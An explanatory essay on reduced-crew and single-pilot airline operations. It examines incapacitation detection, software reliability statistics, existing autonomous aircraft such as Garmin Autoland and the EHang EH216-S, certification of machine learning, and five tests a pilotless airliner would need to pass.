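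Medical standards for airline pilots already assume that someone else can take over. Under a guideline known as the 1% rule, doctors may accept a risk of sudden incapacitation of about 1% a year. Spread over the 8,760 hours in a year, that is roughly one in a million per hour. The usual justification assumes that incapacitation endangers the aircraft only in the tenth of the flight nearest the ground, and that the second pilot then fails to save it one time in 100:

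10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

This gives a risk of one in a billion, the same limit that certification rules set for a catastrophic system failure. With one pilot for the whole flight, the factor of 1/100 disappears, and the risk is 100 times higher unless automation takes over as dependably as a second pilot would. Under eMCO the risk increases less, because both pilots are on duty near the ground. In cruise the autopilot can hold the aircraft steady for a while, but something must detect that the pilot on duty is incapacitated and wake the other pilot.

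A system for detecting pilot incapacitation has to do as well as a human colleague. In a 1971 simulator study that Zon and Roelen cite, pilots took between 30 seconds and four minutes to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated, averaging a minute and a half. Cameras can track blinking and closing eyelids, but sunglasses and changing light may prevent them from working. Heart and brain sensors provide more information, but pilots are unlikely to agree to wear them. Software could look for illogical inputs, but a healthy pilot may not need to make any inputs for long stretches of cruise. A button that the pilot must press at intervals, as train drivers do, would show that the pilot was awake but not necessarily thinking clearly.

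Cabin crew could look in every 15 minutes. If a pilot fell ill at a random moment, the next visit would come seven and a half minutes later on average, five times as long as a colleague took to notice in the 1971 study. Cargo flights usually have no cabin crew. Zon and Roelen concluded that no available equipment detects incapacitation as well as a second pilot.

### Checks, oxygen masks and toilet breaks

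Cross-checks pose a similar problem. A computer can compare a selected altitude with the one the controllers sent, or ask for confirmation before a pilot shuts down an engine. It cannot yet check every decision, such as whether to divert for a passenger who seems to be getting better. The pilot must then check that decision alone, and is likely to repeat any misunderstanding that led to a mistake. Zon and Roelen found no technology or procedure that fully made up for this.

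If an aircraft suddenly loses cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, people can still act usefully for about 15 to 30 seconds. A pilot on duty can put on an oxygen mask in that time, but it is unclear whether a sleeping pilot could, because he would first have to wake up and understand what is happening.

The pilot flying also has to keep their seat belt on in case of turbulence. But healthy pilots go to the toilet on average about every two hours, and the period lasts two and a half. Pilots in the A320 experiment thought going that long without a break was nearly impossible and perhaps a bigger problem than fatigue. A pilot who cannot wait has to wake a colleague, who may need up to 35 minutes to recover. For part of that time, the aircraft would have one pilot in the toilet and the other not yet fit to fly.

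A shorter period would help with toilet breaks, boredom and deep sleep, but the resting pilot would sleep less. The researchers did not determine the best length.

### What "not demonstrated" means

Zon and Roelen concluded that an equivalent level of safety "can currently not be demonstrated". They had no means of measuring whether the risk was higher with one pilot on duty. Even if nine crews had all performed perfectly, the true failure rate in those scenarios could still have been as high as 28%.

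Part of the gap arose because manufacturers did not explain how their systems would meet their design aims. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck list seven such aims that Airbus presented in 2022, including better handling of incapacitation, simpler controls, more help with failures and a safe way to take toilet breaks. Without an explanation, the researchers could not judge the equipment meant to make up for the missing pilot, and their experiments used ordinary cockpits without it. Manufacturers may have good commercial reasons for secrecy, but they cannot expect credit for their systems without describing them.

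The conclusion is stronger for today's cockpits than for future, redesigned ones, for which the study offers little evidence either way. In a current airliner, a pilot left alone loses a colleague who would cross-check their work and notice if they fell ill, and nothing on board fully replaces those checks. That is a good reason to expect some loss of safety, although nobody has measured it.

Under the proposal, a pilot who has slept for an hour and a half may also be more alert for the landing, a benefit that the study did not measure. Tiredness is already widespread among European pilots. In the A320 experiment, one of the two first officers who completed the full rest was clearly less tired afterwards than his captain, while the other was not. If airlines offered the longer rest on flights that already have two pilots, without lengthening anyone's duty, they might make the end of the flight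 somewhat safer, though the middle would be less safe.

EASA accepted the conclusion but limited it to current cockpit designs. It now wants manufacturers to develop a "Smart Cockpit" that would reduce workload and monitor the crew's alertness, and to prove the new systems on two-pilot flights first. This order is sensible because an alertness monitor that often raised false alarms or missed a dozing pilot would do little harm with a colleague in the next seat, and the airline would collect data on its errors. Two-pilot crews would also benefit immediately from any equipment that worked.

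### Aircraft that already fly with one pilot

Many small jets fly with one pilot. European regulators have certified several types for single-pilot flight, including the Pilatus PC-24 and the HondaJet, on conditions such as having a working autopilot. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck do not think the practice can simply be extended to airliners. Their reason is that regulators accept a lower level of safety for small aircraft, partly because fewer people would die in a crash.

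Regulators can also withdraw permission to fly with fewer pilots. The FAA certified some older Cessna Citation jets for two pilots but allowed specially trained pilots to fly them alone under exemptions. It withdrew the exemptions in September 2026, and by October people were discussing how pilots might get them restored. Newer Citations certified for one pilot do not need an exemption. The withdrawal is not a measure of how much safety a second pilot adds.

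Accident records might show how much a second pilot helps, but a fair comparison is hard to make. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck cite American investigators' figures for 1980–89. On charter and other on-demand flights, 32 incapacitations led to 32 deaths, all on flights with one pilot. Scheduled airline flights had 51 incapacitations, and in every case the other pilot recovered the aircraft.

The figures probably exaggerate this contrast, because they come from accident data, which would be unlikely to include a lone pilot who felt ill, landed and went home. Small aircraft in the 1980s had no system that could land them if the pilot collapsed, whereas some now have one. The figures also cover only incapacitation, which causes a small share of accidents.

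A broader comparison would need the hours that one- and two-pilot crews flew in the same type of aircraft. Even then, many lone pilots own their aircraft and fly part-time, while two-pilot crews are more often professionals with stricter training and a company dispatcher. A higher accident rate among lone pilots could be due to any of these differences. When the task force compared crews of two and three in 1981, both groups were at least professional airline pilots.

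### Where the savings would come from

Airlines could hope to save pilot hours by using smaller crews on long flights. If two pilots, resting in turns, could fly a 12-hour flight that now carries three, the airline would need a third fewer pilot hours. But the law limits how long a pilot may be on duty, and the limit is longer with a third pilot on board. Two pilots could fly the route only if regulators extended their duty limit to account for the new rest periods.

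Zon and Roelen found no sign that regulators planned to change the duty limits. They reviewed an airline's costs, including fuel, maintenance and insurance, and found that eMCO would leave most of them unchanged. An airline would have to pay for new equipment, procedures and training, and a flight that needs two pilots today would still need two. They therefore expected no economic benefit unless the duty limits changed.

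In 2017 the Swiss bank UBS estimated that airlines could save about $35 billion a year, mostly by flying without pilots. Letting one of two pilots sleep in cruise would save only a small part of that. UBS was writing for investors, who are interested in what a technology might eventually earn.

Changing the duty limits would make eMCO financially worthwhile, but it could also affect safety by making pilots slower to ask for help. If a flight could legally reach its destination only because each pilot had rested, interrupting that rest might force it to land somewhere else. Pilots in both experiments raised this concern. A first officer with a dizzy passenger would have to weigh waking the captain against stranding several hundred people, and some pilots hesitated even in a simulator, where nothing was at stake.

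Flying the whole journey with one pilot would save more, but most versions of single-pilot operations would add costs that offset some of the saving. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck point out that a trained backup among the cabin crew would have to be on every flight and stay in practice. A pilot on the ground who assisted one flight throughout would cost about as much as one in the cockpit. A ground pilot who looked after several flights would be cheaper, but would depend on a secure radio link and might have to take over in an unfamiliar emergency after hours of uneventful monitoring.

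### Who wants what

Airbus has pushed hardest for flying with fewer pilots. Reuters reported in 2021 that Airbus was working with Cathay Pacific on a plan to fly A350s with one pilot at the controls in cruise from 2025. Regulators had not allowed it by then. An aircraft that needs fewer pilots would be easier to sell, so Airbus has an interest in presenting the remaining problems as solvable, though it also knows better than anyone else what its systems can do.

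Pilots' unions in Europe and America campaign against any reduction below two pilots. They argue that a second pilot is the best protection against illness, mistakes and surprises, and that manufacturers and airlines want the change to save money. The unions have an interest in protecting jobs, but their members' lives are also at stake. ALPA also resisted the two-pilot cockpit before 1981, and airline flying has become much safer since, so a union's objection doesn't by itself show that a change is dangerous. However, the independent researchers largely agreed with the unions about cross-checks and incapacitation.

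The researchers consulted both sides of the debate. *Final Report on Stakeholder Engagement* (Ferraiuolo, 2025) lists Airbus, Embraer and Dassault, the international and European pilots' federations, the airlines' association IATA, air traffic controllers and several regulators. Because the subject was sensitive, EASA asked the team in September 2023 to stop updating the project's website, and the team did not present its work at public conferences. This may have kept the debate calmer, but it can't have helped recruitment. Pilots who volunteered for a study that many colleagues opposed may also have been atypical.

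Passengers are wary, though surveys have often asked them about a more extreme change. UBS questioned about 8,000 people in several countries for its 2017 report. Of these, 54% said they were unlikely to take a flight without a pilot, and 17% said they were likely to. Those answers are weak evidence of how passengers would feel about a flight with two pilots on board, one of them asleep. Many may not know that pilots already nap in their seats on some airlines. Answers to a hypothetical question also poorly predict what people do when they see the fares. Public opinion may determine whether an airline is willing to try the idea, but it is not evidence about the risk.

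The hardest requirement for single-pilot operations is that the aircraft must cope if its only pilot collapses. According to Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, it would then have to continue or abandon a takeoff, choose an airport, fly there and land without help from the cockpit. They conclude that the aircraft would need to be able to fly almost fully autonomously, leaving the pilot to make decisions when something unforeseen happened. A manufacturer that could prove such an aircraft safe would have completed most of the work needed to remove the last pilot as well.

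## What it would take to show that pilots are no longer needed

Fatal accidents are now so rare that a new kind of aircraft could fly for years without one and still be more dangerous than the airliners it replaced. Anyone who wants to remove the last pilot therefore has to show how safe the aircraft is before it has flown enough for its accident rate to be measured.

### Three billion hours without a failure

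Suppose a computer flies an airliner, nobody can take over, and a failure of the computer would destroy the aircraft. Certification rules allow such a failure about once in a billion flight hours. The direct way to check is to fly many copies and count the failures. If failures arrive at random at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is:

P(no failures) = e^(−λT)

A clean record might just be luck. For 95% confidence that the rate is below the limit, the test must be so long that a system exactly at the limit would have only a 5% chance of getting through it without a failure:

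e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λT = ln 20 ≈ 3

If λ is one in a billion, T is 3 billion hours. According to Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026), the world's jet fleet flew 78.3 million hours in 2025 and 1,969 million from 1959 to 2025. At the 2025 rate, the test would take the whole fleet 38 years, and the total since 1959 is only two-thirds of the hours needed. Boeing leaves out turboprops and Soviet- and Chinese-built jets, but including them would not change the conclusion.

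A system that met the limit could also fail the test. If its true failure rate were half the limit, it would have only a 22% chance of flying 3 billion hours without a failure. If the rate were a tenth of the limit, the chance would be 74%. A single failure during the test would raise the requirement to 4.7 billion hours.

NASA researchers Butler and Finelli set out the problem in 1993 in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They used a stricter target, one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, and calculated that 10,000 copies of the system running continuously would take 114 years on average to produce one failure. They also examined two ways around the problem.

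One way to try to show that automation is reliable enough to fly without pilots is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, successive fixes cut the chance of failure per input from 98% to less than 0.1%. Extending that trend to the target reliability would mean removing 23 faults. Finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years of testing, because the easily found faults are removed first and the remaining ones rarely cause failures.

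The other is to have several teams write the software separately and let the versions vote. Separate teams make similar mistakes, so the versions don't fail independently. If they did, and each of three versions failed once in 10,000 hours, two would fail together only about three times in 100 million hours. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of one program failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Voting can still help, but measuring how often the versions fail together requires the same impossibly long test.

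In the same year, Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a clean record should lead a reasonable observer to expect. They used Bayesian statistics, in which a person starts with a prior belief and revises it as evidence arrives. For an observer who starts with no idea of the failure rate, the chance of surviving another t hours after t₀ hours without a failure is:

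R(t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, an observer who knows nothing about the design can expect even odds of another 1,000. For even odds of a billion hours without a failure, this observer must already have seen a billion. An observer who knows something about the design can start from a stronger belief, but then hardly any of the final confidence comes from the test rather than from that belief.

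Such a strict limit has a practical basis, even if nobody can check it. Littlewood and Strigini point out that at a rate of one failure in a billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one-in-ten chance of a single such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many systems that could fail.

One fair objection to holding pilotless aircraft to this test is that no flight control software has ever passed it. Regulators approve such software on evidence of careful development, and airliners that use it have an excellent record. But those airliners had pilots, who sometimes rescued the aircraft when the software went wrong. The false nose-down commands on Qantas 72 came from a fault that investigators had seen on no other flight in 28 million hours. If the fault's true rate was one occurrence in 28 million hours, a 10-million-hour test would have had about a 70% chance of missing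 it.

### Matching today's accident rate

A pilotless airliner could be as safe as today's flights without meeting the one-in-a-billion limit. Airliners now have one fatal accident in about 14 million flight hours, so by the same formula, showing that a pilotless airliner is as safe would take 42 million hours, or 17 million flights, without a fatal accident. The whole jet fleet flies that many hours in a little over six months, but 1,000 aircraft of a new type, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 14 years.

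The number of hours required depends on the benchmark. IATA's rate includes turboprops, which have more accidents. Boeing counts 31 fatal jet accidents from 2016 to 2025. An earlier edition of its summary, reported by the Flight Safety Foundation, put total jet hours at 1.26 billion up to 2014, so jets must have flown roughly 650 million hours in those ten years. That is one fatal accident in about 21 million hours, and showing that automation matches this rate would take 63 million hours without a fatal accident. Boeing's count leaves out Air India 171 because its official cause category was still "unknown".

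Again, allowing no fatal accidents is too strict a test for a good aircraft. A pilotless fleet twice as safe as today's flights would still have a 78% chance of at least one fatal accident in 42 million hours. A fairer test would allow some accidents. With up to 12 fatal accidents in 270 million hours, for example, we could still conclude with 95% confidence that the fleet was safer than today's flights. A fleet twice as safe would have about an 80% chance of passing. The test would require as many hours as the world's jets fly in three and a half years.

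Piloted flying has become much safer over the past decade, so an automated system that matched its safety at the start of a 14-year trial might be less safe than piloted flying by the end.

### Why piloted flights cannot supply the hours

Airlines fly tens of millions of hours a year with the autopilot on, but their accident rate measures the safety of the automation and crew together. It leaves out the failures that crews corrected and the storms they steered around, so it can't show how safe the automation would be without pilots.

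Airlines could record every intervention and ask what would have happened without it. This would be very useful for finding weaknesses but would not give a reliable accident rate. If crews meet a malfunction on a fifth of flights, as cockpit observers found, reviewers would have nearly 8 million flights a year to judge. If they were wrong in one case in 10,000 about whether the aircraft would have crashed, they would make more than 700 errors a year while trying to estimate a total of about seven accidents. Reviewers could consider only serious malfunctions, but they would then have to be sure that the others would have been harmless without a crew.

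### Ways to need fewer hours

A manufacturer could install the new system on ordinary airliners and let it run silently, working out what it would do while the pilots fly. Five thousand airliners with average use would collect 42 million hours in less than three and a half years, in real weather and with real equipment faults. Engineers could look at every case where the system and the crew disagreed.

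Silent running works until the crew and the silent system choose differently. If the crew turns left when the system would have turned right, the recording doesn't show what would have happened after a right turn. Small differences cause the same problem, because an aircraft that is slightly slower or higher needs different inputs a few seconds later. Engineers would have to simulate the rest of the flight. The silent system also never faces the problems that the crew avoided. Silent running can therefore show that a system is not ready, sometimes within days, but a clean record is much weaker evidence that it is ready.

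Simulation can supply almost any number of hours. Ten thousand simulators, each running 100 times faster than real time, would complete 3 billion hours in about four months. That was out of reach in 1993, and Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that cheaper computing has changed this. They argue that the doubt is now whether the simulator is accurate and whether the program that marks each run as a pass or a failure can be trusted. A simulator contains only the hazards that people put into it. If real flights meet an unmodelled hazard once in 10 million hours, even 3 billion simulated hours will not include it. Boeing's simulator tests of the 737 MAX left out the alarms that a bad sensor would set off, and running the same tests more times would not have helped.

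Formal verification uses mathematical proof instead of samples. Engineers can prove, for instance, that the software never commands a nose angle beyond a set limit, whatever inputs it receives, including ones that would never come up in testing. The tools are much better than they were in 1993. But Littlewood and Strigini's main reservation, that a proof concerns a written description of the aircraft and its surroundings, still applies. On Turkish Airlines 1951, the autothrottle did what its designers intended. A proof of that would have been correct, but the aircraft would still have crashed because the indicated height was wrong.

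Proof can still support the claim that software contains no faults at all, which Littlewood and Strigini distinguish in their 2011 article from the claim that it fails rarely. A small, simple program might have a good chance of being perfect, and a perfect program needs no billion-hour test. This favours designs in which a safety monitor simple enough to verify can overrule a large and complicated system. This approach helps less when the difficult part is deciding what to do, such as where to land without engines.

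Gradual deployment means starting where a crash would do the least harm, such as on cargo flights over thinly populated land, and expanding as the record grows, so that each stage provides evidence for the next. But an observer who knows only that the system has not failed so far would give it an even chance of doubling its flying hours without a failure. By that reasoning, a fleet with 42,000 failure-free hours would have a one-in-1,000 chance of reaching 42 million. Engineers know more about the system, so the real odds should be better, but the calculation shows that a short record is weak evidence by itself.

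Counting flights instead of hours would make the demonstration faster and arguably fairer, since takeoff and landing are the riskiest phases. Five hundred small freighters making six short flights a day on 300 days a year would complete 17 million flights in about 19 years, but those flights would represent only small freighters on short routes. A software update that corrects one fault can also introduce another, so somebody would have to decide how much of the earlier flying still counted after each update.

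Littlewood and Strigini considered whether these kinds of evidence could together make up the shortfall. They concluded that combining them supports a stronger claim than any one alone, but not stronger by several factors of ten. They have since stressed that they never set a fixed numerical limit. How much anyone can establish depends on the system and on how its designers have prepared for testing.

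### What already flies without a pilot's help

Several systems now do parts of the job. They differ in what happens if the automation fails.

| System | What it does | Who can take over | Where it operates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garmin Autoland | Chooses an airport and lands | Usually nobody, if the pilot is incapacitated | Small aircraft, in emergencies |
| EHang EH216-S | Flies a set route with up to two passengers | Staff on the ground | Short, low flights at approved sites in China |
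| Reliable Robotics' Cessna Caravan | Taxis, takes off, flies and lands | A pilot on the ground | Test flights |
| Embraer automatic takeoff | Raises the nose and begins the climb | Two pilots on board | One airliner type, approved in Brazil |

Garmin's Autoland comes closest to having no human fallback. Anyone on board can start it by pressing a button, and it also starts by itself if the pilot stops responding or the cabin loses pressure. US regulators first certified it in May 2020. By October 2026, more than 2,500 aircraft of over 15 models had it (Daleo, 2026, *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*), and there had been one recorded activation in a real emergency. In September 2026, American and European regulators approved it for the PC-12 Pro, a single-engine turboprop (Ryan, 2026, *PC-12 PRO Autoland Gains FAA, EASA Approval*).

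That one activation was on 20 December 2025, in a twin-engine turboprop carrying two pilots and no passengers (AIN, *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation*, 2025). The plane was climbing out of Aspen, Colorado, when it lost cabin pressure at 23,000 feet. The pilots put on oxygen masks, and Autoland engaged automatically. It chose an airport near Denver, flew there, lowered the flaps and landing gear, landed, braked to a stop and shut down the engines.

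Neither pilot was incapacitated. The company managing the aircraft said the pilots left the system on because they were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains, did not know why the pressure had gone, and could not use only some of its functions. They watched it throughout and were ready to take over. The landing is good evidence that Autoland can work outside a test, but the flight still had a human fallback. One success in one attempt is also statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as 5%.

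The flight also depended on people outside the aircraft. Autoland announced "pilot incapacitation" over the radio, which was untrue. The controller treated the aircraft as unable to communicate, cleared it to land on any runway and kept other traffic away. Controllers could not do this for every arrival at a busy airport.

Garmin did not have to make Autoland as reliable as the automatic landing systems on airliners. According to The Air Current, regulators accepted a lower standard because a flight that has lost its only pilot is unlikely to land safely without the system. If Autoland failed once in 1,000 landings, to take an invented figure, it would still save nearly every aircraft whose pilot had collapsed. But if airliners used a system with that failure rate on all 38.7 million flights a year, it would fail almost 39,000 times a year. Autoland's approval as a last resort is therefore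 little evidence that it could replace a healthy crew. Garmin has said it is reconsidering some of its assumptions now that conscious pilots have used the system, and the FAA said it would investigate the event.

China has gone furthest in allowing passenger flights without a pilot on board. In October 2023 its aviation regulator certified the EH216-S, a two-seat electric aircraft with 16 propellers and no controls for the people inside. In March 2025 the regulator granted the first certificates to operate it commercially, initially for uses such as sightseeing. The aircraft has a range of about 30 kilometres and follows routes its operators set in advance. Staff at a ground control centre monitor it and can intervene over a data link.

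These limits remove much of what makes airline flying difficult. An operator can choose the weather and the route, and the aircraft is never more than a few minutes from a landing place. This is a sensible way to begin, but the record will not transfer to an airliner crossing an ocean. The record will also grow slowly, since even 100,000 flights of 20 minutes add up to about 33,000 hours, less than a thousandth of the 42 million needed to match today's airlines.

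Autonomous cargo projects use larger aircraft. In November 2023, Reliable Robotics flew a Cessna Caravan, a single-engine turboprop common on short cargo routes, with nobody on board. A pilot supervised the flight in California, which lasted about 12 minutes, from a control centre some 50 miles away. Cargo flights put fewer people at risk, but a crash can still kill people on the ground. In 2025, the crash of a UPS freighter at Louisville killed three people on board and 11 on the ground, according to Boeing.

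A remote pilot is still a human fallback. Like the ground pilots proposed for single-pilot airliners, remote supervisors depend on a working link and on staying alert through uneventful hours. If one person supervises ten aircraft, a storm or a jammed satellite signal may cause trouble on several at once. Companies often call aircraft "autonomous" whether or not they rely on a remote supervisor. An aircraft needs no human fallback only if it can finish the flight safely when nobody on the ground responds.

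Embraer's automatic takeoff system is the least autonomous of the four, but it is on an airliner with up to 146 seats. Its main commercial attraction is that the computer raises the nose in nearly the same way each time, which lets the aircraft make better use of a given runway. Daleo reports that Embraer applied for American approval in 2021 and that the FAA proposed its criteria in October 2026. The FAA had to write special conditions because its existing rules are based on a pilot flying the takeoff. It took five years to reach proposed criteria for a function that lasts a few seconds and is monitored by two pilots. Later applications may go faster once the criteria exist, but a pilotless airliner would need new rules for every phase of flight.

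### Certifying machine learning

None of the tasks in the table necessarily requires machine learning, in which a program derives its behaviour from examples, but recognising an unmarked obstacle on a runway or understanding a controller's unusual request probably does. In an Airbus research project that ended in 2020, an A350 took off and landed automatically with the help of cameras and image recognition. Pilots were on board, and most of the project's roughly 500 flights were for collecting video.

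Regulators' usual methods work poorly for neural networks. For conventional flight software, engineers trace each requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests that check that code. A neural network contains a great many numbers that training has adjusted until the outputs fit a set of examples. No particular number corresponds to a requirement, so an inspector cannot trace one to the other. The examples partly replace the requirements, and the network may give a confident wrong answer when it encounters a hazard they did not include.

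EASA published its first proposed rules on AI in November 2025. They set general standards for AI that helps people do a task or shares it with them. The consultation ended in March 2026, and EASA had still not published its responses in September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal is to apply the standards to particular parts of aviation. In June EASA also extended its concept paper, which is not a rule, to what it calls advanced automation, including operations in which the human user is "remotely present, or not present". It also covers reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error.

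The products closest to use in the cockpit are more modest. Kairós Aeroespacial's program, one of ten finalists in a September EASA competition, helps crews compare their options in an abnormal situation. The company says the pilot still makes the decision.

In the United States, the FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI recommends starting with uses in which a failure would do little harm. It separates software that finishes learning before certification from software that keeps learning in service. The second kind is harder to approve because it may change after inspectors have examined it. The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) proposes four categories of automation, assigned task by task. The category would help determine how reliable the system must be and what qualifications the pilot needs. An aircraft could then have a highly automated landing but an ordinary takeoff, so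 automation could be introduced gradually.

Neither agency has adopted rules under which a machine-learning system could replace an airline crew. Their absence reflects a lack of applications as much as the state of the technology, since regulators rarely write rules for products that nobody has submitted. But without rules, a manufacturer that started today would not know what evidence it had to produce.

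### Five tests

The safety case for pilots rests on specific things that crews do. To show that pilots are no longer needed, an aircraft without them would have to pass each of the following tests.

1. It continues safely after losing sensors. An independent team disables or falsifies the airspeed, height, angle-of-attack and satellite data, separately and together, in every phase of flight. The aircraft must notice and land without help, where today's autopilot would disconnect.
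2. It copes with events its designers did not foresee. People with no part in the design invent emergencies after the software is final, and airline crews face the same ones in a simulator. The aircraft must do at least as well as the crews, including on problems like a double engine failure at low height or dozens of contradictory fault messages.
3. Something independent replaces the cross-checks between pilots. Testers plant errors in routes, weights, altitudes and controllers' instructions, and the system must catch at least as large a share as two pilots do.
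4. Nobody can bring it down through a ground link. The aircraft must land safely if the link fails at any moment, and hired attackers must be unable to make it accept a dangerous command. Staff with legitimate access must not be able to do so alone either, or the danger of a Germanwings crash would only move to the ground.
5. It produces a measured net gain. Counting every cause, including software, ground staff and sabotage, its accident rate must be lower than that of piloted flights of the same kind.

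The first four tests need far fewer hours than the fifth, because testers can create the emergency instead of waiting for it. If an aircraft survives 3,000 varied sensor failures in a row, we can be 95% confident that it would crash in fewer than one in 1,000 such cases. If failures that serious occur on one flight in 100,000, they would cause a crash on fewer than one flight in 100 million, about 18 times rarer than fatal accidents are today. This holds only if the tests resemble real failures, which is easier to arrange for blocked probes than for unforeseen events.

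The third test is less demanding than one might expect, because pilots missed 44% of the wrong entries in the flight management computer in the sample that the FAA cites. Software that compares every entry with the flight plan, the weather forecast and the aircraft's measured weight might well do better. It would have more difficulty catching errors of judgement, and the European study of reduced crews found no full substitute for a colleague in catching those.

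The fifth test has to compare pilotless flights with similar piloted flights. Over 2021–2025, IATA recorded 9.37 accidents per million flights among African airlines, about 50 times the rate of 0.18 in North Asia. A pilotless fleet that flew only in North Asia could therefore be far safer than the world average and still less safe than piloted flights in the same region. Investigators would also have to publish their findings. IATA reports that only 63% of the accident investigations conducted between 2019 and 2023 resulted in reports that met international obligations.

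### Whether the tests are within reach

Engineers have reason to be optimistic about the first, third and fourth tests. Computers can already estimate airspeed from other measurements when the probes disagree, and cameras and inertial sensors can check a satellite position. Autoland shows that a certified system can select an airport and land there, and an aircraft that can do this at any time can survive losing its ground link. A computer also reacts immediately, which might have allowed the airliner that ditched in the Hudson after a bird strike to reach a runway.

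Supporters can also argue that waiting for statistical proof would be a mistake. Regulators did not ask for 3 billion clean hours before they approved fly-by-wire controls. If good evidence suggested that pilotless aircraft would probably be safer, refusing them until the proof was complete could lead to avoidable deaths. Littlewood and Strigini accept a version of this argument. They suggest that society could set a less demanding target for some systems early in their service, as long as everyone treats this as a political decision about acceptable risk and does not overstate the evidence.

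Sceptics can reply that the second test has no natural end, because the next real emergency may not be on any list of invented ones. A crew that mishandles an unusual fault usually loses one aircraft, and other crews may handle it differently, whereas identical software will make the same mistake on every aircraft that meets the same conditions. A false navigation signal over a busy region, or a faulty update, could endanger dozens of flights on the same day. Average accident rates would not reveal this risk until such an event occurred.

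The fifth test is also circular, because regulators would want tens of millions of flight hours before they let pilotless aircraft carry airline passengers, and only a large fleet in service can provide them. Freighters could build up a record first, as smaller two-pilot jets did before airlines dropped the flight engineer, but a fleet of 500 large freighters, each flying 2,000 hours a year, would need 42 years to reach 42 million hours.

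On present evidence, the sceptics have the stronger case for large airliners. Nobody has shown publicly that an airliner can pass even the first test from takeoff to landing, although that test needs no new statistics and a manufacturer could attempt it in a simulator now. For short cargo flights, the aircraft is simpler, the operator can avoid bad weather, and being wrong would do less harm, so regulators could reasonably accept weaker evidence and use those flights to collect more.
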